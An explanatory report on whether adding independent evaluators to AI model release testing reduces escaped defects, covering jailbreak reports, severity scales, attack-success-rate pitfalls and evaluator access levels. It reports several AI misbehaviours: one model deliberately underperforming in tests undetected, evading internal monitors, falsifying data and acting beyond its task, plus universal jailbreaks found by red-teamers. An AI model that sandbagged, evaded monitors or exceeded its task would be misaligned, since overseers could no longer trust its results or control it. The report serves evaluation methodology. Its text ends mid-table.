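# Do more independent evaluators reduce undetected defects in AI model releases?

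## What release testing is and what the question asks

Release testing means checking a new AI model before the public can use it. The developer does most of the work, but outside government institutes, non-profit research groups and security firms also get early access, try to make the model misbehave, and tell the developer what they found. An evaluator is any person, team or organisation that does this. People who want safer releases often ask for more evaluators because they expect a larger group to miss fewer problems, though there are decent reasons to doubt this, or at least to doubt that the effect is large.

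A defect is a behaviour or weakness that other people can reproduce and that either breaks the developer's stated requirements or causes harm. An escaped defect is one that was in the model at release but that nobody found until later.

### From trained model to launch

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and start testing these before a final version exists. OpenAI said in response to a safety questionnaire that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

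According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the big developers' industry body, in-house teams usually start by testing whether the model can do anything severely dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then tests whether they work. Outsiders may join the capability tests or the safeguard tests.

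What evaluators can learn depends on which snapshot of the model they get. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, point out that a snapshot without safeguards shows the model's base capabilities, but that the findings may be obsolete once the developer updates the system. A late snapshot is closer to the product but may still lack some of the protections around the live service, so only testing after release covers the whole system.

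Testers write up what they find, typically with the exchange that caused the problem and a severity rating, and the developer makes changes in response. Ahmad and colleagues describe an early case in which outside testers got past the defences against sexually explicit images in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. OpenAI reinforced those defences before deploying the system.

A current example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external testing for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what it should refuse), followed by fixes. OpenAI then ran regression tests, which retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model, and added new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.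 This is a big improvement, but it was measured on attacks OpenAI already had, while escaped defects come from attacks and situations that nobody tried.

Then the developer decides whether to launch. In the September 2026 report on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and launched with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and for that rating it cited outside testing with a consistent result.

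Models keep changing after launch. When Anthropic put new safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, US government researchers tested both the old and the new ones. That seems better than the norm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. If such an update introduces a defect, evaluators who tested only the earlier version will miss it, however many of them there were.

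### Red-teaming, audits and system cards

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find defects. People do it by hand, with automated tools, or with both. The most sought-after finding is a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that British government red-teamers found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them to try.

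An audit checks a model, or its developer's claims and practices, against stated criteria. People also use "audit" for almost any outside scrutiny, which blurs the difference between auditing and red-teaming. An auditor may confirm that a developer kept every promise in its safety policy without finding a defect, since the promises may have concerned thresholds, security procedures and who approves what. Brundage and colleagues want audits to both verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems, with deep access to non-public information. They say nothing had fully met that definition by the end of 2025, though they count an outside review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

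A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, assesses the card's transparency and verifiability without testing the model. Cards are the main public record of release testing, but the record is patchy. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, and that developers sometimes do not name them.

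### Who the evaluators are

First-party evaluators are the developer's own staff. Second-party evaluators are outsiders the developer hires to do a job it has defined. Third-party evaluators are independent, meaning they choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. The unit here is the organisation, so a government institute counts as one evaluator however many people it assigns.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models from the major developers, usually before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations,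 and developers frequently gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. These agreements are voluntary, as Tom's Hardware noted.

Among private organisations, METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive or scheme. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking ability. SecureBio specialises in biological risk and tests snapshots as close as possible to the version to be released to the public.

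The distinction between hired and independent evaluators is blurry in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms for its third-party assessors, including METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline and which never depends on the results. An evaluator on these terms may be honest and free to choose its methods, but it is not independent in the way that a tax inspector is. Brundage and colleagues make the broader point that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access.

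Governments can also disrupt these arrangements. In September 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that no organisation outside the United States had received that model. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, if the Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) is right. The number of evaluators on a release can therefore rise or fall for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with how defective the model is.

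### The claim

The testable claim is that adding one independent evaluator to a release, with everything else held equal, reduces the number of escaped defects.

"Everything else" includes the model, the in-house testing, the days available before launch, the developer's capacity to fix things, and how heavily people use and probe the model afterwards. It also includes testing effort, which is hard to separate from the number of evaluators. A new evaluator who works 200 hours adds both a fresh perspective and 200 hours of testing, so if escaped defects fall, either could be the cause. A developer with a budget for those hours could instead give them to an evaluator who already knows the model. Adding an evaluator could easily be better than doing nothing but worse than paying an existing one for another month.

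The effect of adding an evaluator also depends on what that evaluator does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, or add expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. An assessor who confirms the developer's tests may never run the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations had the infrastructure to repeat them. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure, a useful contribution that would not appear in a count of defects found.

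The argument for adding independent evaluators is that people with different expertise test for different things. A virologist will try things that a security engineer would not think of. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders guard against groupthink and do not share the developer's interest in launching on time. They also suggest that a developer who expects outside review may invest earlier in safeguards, so an evaluator could reduce defects even without finding any.

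There is some evidence that outside evaluators catch real problems. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety issues that developers fixed before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the same two institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Both sources have a stake in the matter (several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators), but I see no reason to disbelieve them on this. These catches don't establish that outside testing reduced escapes, however, because the in-house team might have found the same problems before release. To credit an evaluator with preventing an escape, we would need to know what would have happened without it, and system cards do not record that.

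GPT-6 Astra shows the same difficulty. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's summary of the system card, says that UK AISI reported that the model sometimes took actions outside the scope of its task, and that Apollo Research reported on how often it falsified data. The two evaluators reported different problems, but they may have run different tests, and a single evaluator with time for both sets might have reported both problems.

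Adding evaluators may not reduce undetected defects, for several reasons. Evaluators may miss the same things, in which case a fifth adds little to the first four. This is quite likely when most of them have only the access of an ordinary user, as Brundage and colleagues found, or when the developer supplies the list of requests to try. Evaluators may also have to share the same few weeks before a launch, and each new organisation needs contracts, secure access and somebody at the developer to answer its questions and read its report. Good evaluators are scarce as well. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely. Finally, a developer may hear about a defect and not fix it.

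### Reported, fixed, escaped

Much of the confusion arises because "more evaluators found more problems" can mean that developers received more reports, that they fixed more defects, or that fewer undetected defects reached release. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a model has 20 defects before launch, and users would run into all of them within a year. One evaluator finds 8, and the developer has time to fix 5. A second evaluator of equal skill also finds 8, including 6 that the first one found. The developer still has time to fix 5.

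| | One evaluator | Two evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Defects reported, counting repeats | 8 | 16 |
| Different defects found | 8 | 10 |
| Defects fixed before launch | 5 | 5 |
| Known defects left in the model | 3 | 5 |
| Escaped defects | 12 | 10 |
| All defects in the released model | 15 | 15 |

In this invented example, adding a second evaluator doubled the number of reports and reduced the number of defects that escaped detection by a sixth, but the released model had as many defects as before. The second evaluator might still have helped by showing the developer a worse defect to work on. The number that escaped detection would have fallen to 4 if the two evaluators had found entirely different defects, and would not have fallen at all if both had found the same 8.

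OpenAI disclosed at launch that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage tasks. These weaknesses were not escaped defects, because OpenAI knew about them. A study that counts only escaped defects would leave them out, so it also needs to count known defects left in at launch.

Not every report is a defect. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after it came out, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. An extra evaluator can raise the number of reports by submitting more claims like this, without changing anything else.

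### Why it matters now

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit, under an act the governor signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California and New York regulate the same developers but don't require an audit.

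The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded signing, is fairly strict about auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, meaning whether it published a safety framework, followed it, and has working internal controls. The bill doesn't require anyone to search the model for defects. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report published with each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the bill sets no number of evaluators or minimum testing time. A developer could comply with one evaluator working for three months or with six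 working for two weeks each.

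## Counting the defects that appear after release

To find out whether six evaluators working for two weeks each miss fewer defects than one working for three months, researchers have to count the defects that appear after each release in the same way every time. They need rules for what qualifies as a defect, when two reports describe the same one, how serious it is, how long to keep watching, and how to adjust for the number of people using the model. They need to set these rules before seeing the reports, because choosing them afterward would let them get almost any answer they like.

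### What counts as one defect

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That breadth suits a reporting form, which should take in as much as possible, but two careful people could disagree about whether an implicit policy was broken, because nobody has written it down. A count should keep to the narrower definition of a defect and use only requirements that the developer had published by launch. Counting incidents, which *FLARE-AI* defines as real events that have already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, is not a substitute, because one defect can cause many incidents or none.

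Even with a written rule, people will disagree about what counts as a defect. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, concluded that there had been no jailbreak and that the model had done routine defensive work, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The same report therefore adds one defect or none to Fable 5's total, depending on whose judgment is used.

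Published test sets have this problem too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a well-known jailbreak study against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answered all ten would therefore have between one and eight violations, depending on how the borderline requests are judged. The best remedy is probably to have two people judge each report without knowing how many evaluators tested the release, and a third decide when they disagree.

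Duplicates also make defects hard to count. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, found 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI assembled them from just over 60 publicly documented techniques, so many of the 448 must share techniques, and one good fix might close dozens of them. The jailbreaks found in Grok could therefore come from 448 separate defects or perhaps only ten.

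Merging reports by cause makes the most sense here, so that two reports count as one defect if a single fix stops both. The developer can check this by retesting every open report after each fix, although a broad fix can close unrelated defects at once. Applying the same rule before and after launch matters more. If the in-house team merges its findings by cause but public reports are counted one by one, the release will look worse than it was.

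Duplicate reports are probably getting more common. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic says that as models improve, it more often sees the same software bugs rediscovered independently. These bugs are in ordinary software, but there is no obvious reason why defects in models would be different. Whoever counts the defects should record each one once, at the date of the earliest report, and keep the repeats on file, since a defect that ten people found separately was presumably easy to find.

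### Defects that testing did not miss

A weakness that the developer knew about and accepted at launch, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform in tests unnoticed, isn't an escaped defect. Launching may have been a bad decision, but testing had found the weakness, and another evaluator would only have found it again.

This exclusion is easy to abuse. When someone reports a defect, the developer can claim it already knew, which reclassifies an escape as an accepted risk, and outsiders have no way to check. One solution would be for the developer and its evaluators to give a third party a dated list of known defects before launch. The list could stay confidential until the count is finished.

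A defect introduced by a later update isn't an escape either, because it didn't exist when the evaluators were testing. To find out whether an update introduced a defect, someone has to try to reproduce the reported problem on a stored copy of the launch version, with the safeguards it had at launch. If the problem doesn't appear there, the update introduced it, and such defects may need a separate count.

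Reports often lack the information needed to trace a flaw to a particular version of a model. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect the model's name but not its version, or leave such details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know how the person reached the model. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' products. Reports that nobody can trace to a version should go in a separate column.

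Some cases are less clear. If a technique invented after launch exposes an existing weakness, the defect counts as an escape, even if no evaluator could reasonably have been expected to find it. An evaluator may also find a narrow problem that later turns out to be broader. It seems fair to count that as an escape if the broader problem would have received a higher severity grade.

### Grading severity

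A raw count treats a rude answer and working instructions for a nerve agent as one defect each. There is no agreed scale for all defects, but Anthropic published a draft in July 2026 for one kind, the jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks. It has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. A zero ends the grading there.
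- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, gets zero.

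The grader adds up the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Graders may raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it causes problems in a study of evaluators because the grade depends partly on who found the defect. If a hired red-teamer finds a jailbreak before launch and keeps it private, it scores zero for discoverability, while the same jailbreak posted online after launch gets the maximum score. Escaped defects would therefore look more severe than caught ones even if they were identical.

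The grade also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. At the time, this would have been a serious capability gain. Today the same finding would be no gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A study could avoid both problems by dropping discoverability and grading every defect against the tools that existed on launch day.

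Two scales can also give the same jailbreak opposite scores. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, gives 25% of the score to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to reuse across subjects and 30% to the fidelity of the output. It doesn't count capability gain, so a jailbreak that works perfectly on every model but gives an attacker nothing new would score 10 out of 10 with 0DIN and zero with Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a scale for all developers with axes much like Anthropic's, scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum is taking comments on the scale until December 21, 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

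Developers mostly grade the severity of reports about their own models, often with rubrics they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this encourages understating severity, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming. Gleave has an interest here, as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the incentive is real. A study should use its own graders, keep them the same for every release, and publish the number of defects at each severity level. An average of the levels would mean little because they are meant to rise exponentially.

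### The window and the amount of use

The count should cover the same length of time after each release, or older models will look worse because people have had longer to examine them. Ninety days is reasonable at present, because Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within six months, and reports about an old model become rare once users move on.

The period for counting defects should include only days when people could use the model. After the export order in June 2026, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everybody, and restored it at the start of July. A 90-day window that included this shutdown would contain more than two weeks in which nobody could have found a defect.

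A study should also date each defect by when it was discovered, not when it was published, because researchers often agree to keep a defect private while the developer fixes it. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic allowed 90 days for the bugs it found in other people's software, and will cut this to 30 for serious ones reported from January 2027. With a 90-day embargo, a study that counted only defects published within 90 days of release could find no escaped defects at all. The study should also wait for embargoes to end before it finalizes its count.

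Finally, whoever counts the defects has to record how much people used the model and how hard anyone was trying to break it. The second can matter far more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. They found so many because they had a better way of searching their software, not because it had suddenly got worse.

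### Two measures that disagree

The escape rate is the number of escaped defects per release, within a fixed time and for a stated amount of use. The detection percentage is the number of defects found before release divided by all the defects found before and after it. They sound like two ways of expressing the same thing, but they can rank releases in opposite orders. Take two invented releases:

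| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found before launch | 40 | 90 |
| Escaped defects found within 90 days | 10 | 15 |
| Detection percentage | 80% | 86% |
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Escaped defects per million users | 10 | 1.5 |

B has the higher detection percentage, with 90 of 105 defects caught (about 86%) compared with 40 of 50 (80%) for A. But 15 defects escaped from B and 10 from A, so A did better by the plain count. B did much better on escaped defects per user.

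The detection percentage is a poor guide to whether an extra evaluator helped. Suppose A hires another evaluator, who reports 50 trivial defects that no user would ever have run into. A's percentage rises from 80% to 90%, but the same 10 defects escape. If the new evaluator had instead found just one of those 10, the percentage would have risen only to 82%, even though one fewer defect would have escaped.

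Dividing by users has a different flaw. Ten times the users won't find ten times the defects, because they will mostly run into the same ones. Suppose A launched with 20 undiscovered defects, and any given million users had an even chance of noticing each one. One million users would find about 10, and ten million would find practically all 20, only twice as many. So with equal use A would have had about 20 escapes to B's 15, a much smaller gap than the one in the bottom row of the table.

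It would be better to compare A's total with the number of defects found in B by the time B had been used as much as A was in its whole window. This requires dated defect reports and usage figures, which developers have but outsiders usually don't.

### Where the reports come from

Longpre (2025) writes in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find a flaw in a model tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media. An outside researcher can confidently count only the flaws posted on social media.

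FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, is meant to improve on this. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed let people report anonymously. FLARE-AI requires six fields, asks further questions only where they apply, and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Previously, someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models had to fill in five forms, and there is little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

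FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it won't produce a total count of them. A researcher who combines the recipients' records will find the same report several times. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI makes people report more.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for defects, which gives skilled people a reason to look, but their results are hard to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both companies make participants sign non-disclosure agreements that cover even fixed defects. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anybody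 can submit without signing anything and may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

Some bounties also run for only a month or two, and a burst of reports during one mostly reflects the prize money. Other researchers stay away because they fear legal trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, launched a legal safe harbour for good-faith AI testing in January 2026. This should help where developers adopt it.

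Legally required reports are harder for a developer to avoid, but they cover very little. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review's summary, the definition mostly covers actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill put the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would normally not qualify. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which counts as an incident and is very likely a defect.

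Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the form. These reports are also prompted by incidents, so they will miss defects that have not caused one.

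Developers' own accounts could be the best source, because developers have logs, old versions and reports that nobody else sees. But they also choose what to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warnings that a written record of a model's risks might later help somebody sue, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge reports at all. Some disclosures concern experimental models that developers never released, and these should not be counted as escapes.

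These sources don't include defects that nobody has found, so the detection percentage is an upper bound. If release A still contains 30 undiscovered defects, its testers caught 40 of 80, or 50%, rather than the 80% in the table. A developer's record will also look worse if it offers a generous bounty, because people will find more defects, and better if it ignores the defect reports it receives.

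### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers could instead compare attack success rates, which evaluators often publish. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in making a model misbehave. If one evaluator got 30% before launch and another got 10% on the fixed version, the difference does not necessarily show that the model became safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such conclusions often have no basis. They say a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the tests measure those quantities.

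The first condition can fail when attack methods get different numbers of tries. In one published study, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older one had a single try. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a supposedly safe model 50 times each, and 83% got through at least once. This was close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different judges.

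The same caution applies to new figures. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a public tracker that measures how often models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the best model obeyed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and the worst 94.3%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the worst model's rate for a single attack would be about 17%. Either figure would be legitimate, but an evaluator who reported 17% would appear to have tested a much safer model.

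The second condition often fails because of the judge, usually another AI model, that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose that attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it identifies 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it identifies 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, which gives 60%. The models are equally safe, but their measured rates differ by 14 points. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack method.

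Two attack success rates are comparable if the evaluators used the same requests (ones that really are forbidden), the same number of tries and the same definition of success, and measured and corrected for their judge's errors. Evaluators working under separate contracts will rarely meet all these conditions by chance. FAR.AI gets closer by doing all the testing itself. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running the same attacks on four models and defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

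Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. One reproducible universal jailbreak is a defect regardless of how often other attempts succeed, so their criticism mostly doesn't apply to a count of escaped defects. A finding of no defects is weaker evidence, and depends on the evaluator's methods and effort. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker over $14,000. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found one.

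## Counting evaluators and the effort they put in

A developer that says five evaluators tested its model may mean five organisations, five people at one organisation, five methods, or five runs of one automated tool. These can involve very different amounts of testing, and a developer that wants to look careful will be tempted to use whichever unit gives the largest number.

### Which unit to count

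Organisations are usually the best unit to count when deciding whether to add another evaluator to a release, because developers sign contracts with them and give them access one at a time. The number of organisations is also often the only count outsiders can get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions four private red-teaming organisations that searched for jailbreaks, but gives no names, headcounts or hours. The drawback of counting organisations is that a lone consultant counts the same as a government institute.

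Counting people makes more sense for questions about expertise, such as whether a release needs a virologist, and for bug bounties, where people mostly work separately. Ten colleagues who share notes and tools, by contrast, are closer to one large evaluator than to ten small ones. It makes sense to count methods when the question is which kinds of defect the testing could have found.

Repeated runs of an automated tool don't count as separate evaluators, because they only show how reliably that tool succeeds. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the in-house tests include an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to the model. Anthropic reasonably chose eight runs per model to get tighter error bars. A ninth run might succeed by luck, but it wouldn't try anything the tool is incapable of trying.

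Whether a study counts organisations or people can reverse its result. Suppose three organisations test release X, with two people each for a week, and one organisation tests release Y with twelve people for four weeks. If fewer defects escape from Y, more evaluators will appear to increase escaped defects if the study counts organisations, and to reduce them if it counts people. With 40-hour weeks, X got 240 hours of testing and Y got 1,920, which may explain the difference better than either count. Below, "evaluator" means an organisation.

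### The effort record

A study therefore needs to record what each evaluator did, as well as how many there were:

- Hours of skilled work, added up over everyone involved.
- Queries sent, or computing time for automated tools. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, which covers running Astra but not the attacking models. It also says its attackers have become more efficient, so the same number of GPU-hours buys more searching than it used to.
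- The calendar window, including any days when access was limited.
- The subject, such as hacking, biology or deception.
- The model version. SecureBio tested two versions of Astra for what they could do and two more with safeguards, so "SecureBio tested Astra" could mean four different things.
- The access the evaluator had.
- Whether the evaluator tested the final configuration, meaning the launch model together with the filters, instructions and tools around it.

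Hours and calendar time need separate entries because they limit testing in different ways. Six people working for one week and one person working for six weeks both put in 240 hours, but only the person working for six weeks can design a new test in response to early results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same however long access lasts, so longer access always means more hours. This is fine for comparing policies, but in practice evaluators may put more people on a short job.

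The last entry, for the final configuration, matters because the same model can behave differently after a developer relaxes a filter, adds a tool or changes which requests go to which model, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, so its entry should be "no", even though its work on GPT-5.5 was valuable.

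### Access levels and assurance levels

Recording only "API access" isn't enough, because the term could cover anything from an ordinary user's account to a version of the model with every safeguard off. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how much time they have.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, which means evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs but can't look inside the model. They also get the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints and a version without refusal training, and they can switch safety filters on and off. The developer gives them basic information about the training data, the safeguards and its own test results. The proposal suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models.

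AL2, grey-box access, is for models much more capable than the previous one. It also lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, change how it picks words, and see the probability it gave each possible word and how the safety filters responded. AL3, white-box access, adds access to the model's internal calculations, the filters themselves and full internal test reports. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

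All three levels require at least 20 business days, a figure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", but evaluators have had much less time in practice. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can therefore have more access to the model than AL1 requires but less time, so a study should record the three parts separately.

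The labels can also overstate how much access evaluators had. OpenAI calls the access it gave the four private organisations grey-box because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. That is one of the four kinds of model access that AL2 adds, and OpenAI doesn't mention the other three.

Access levels describe what an evaluator gets. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far other people can rely on an audit's conclusion:

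| Level | Length | Access | Who audits | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box, plus some documents about one system | One organisation or a small team | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, plus internal records and staff interviews | A lead auditor, perhaps with subcontractors | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
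| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box, plus authority to examine anything | Several auditors | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and surprise inspections | Several teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways to cheat; tampered hardware |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer might have to choose between one deeper audit and two shallower ones.

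This scale makes evaluators harder to count. An AAL-2 audit with three subcontractors has one evaluator if we count only the organisation responsible for the conclusion, and four if we count every organisation that examined the model. Higher levels also tend to involve more auditors. If developers adopt the scale, releases with more auditors will also have had longer audits with deeper access, so anyone comparing releases only by number of auditors would attribute all of the benefit to the extra auditors.

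### The outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how three contracted organisations had tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its account is more detailed than most, but has large gaps:

| | Trajectory Labs | 10a Labs | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 74 | Unknown | Unknown |
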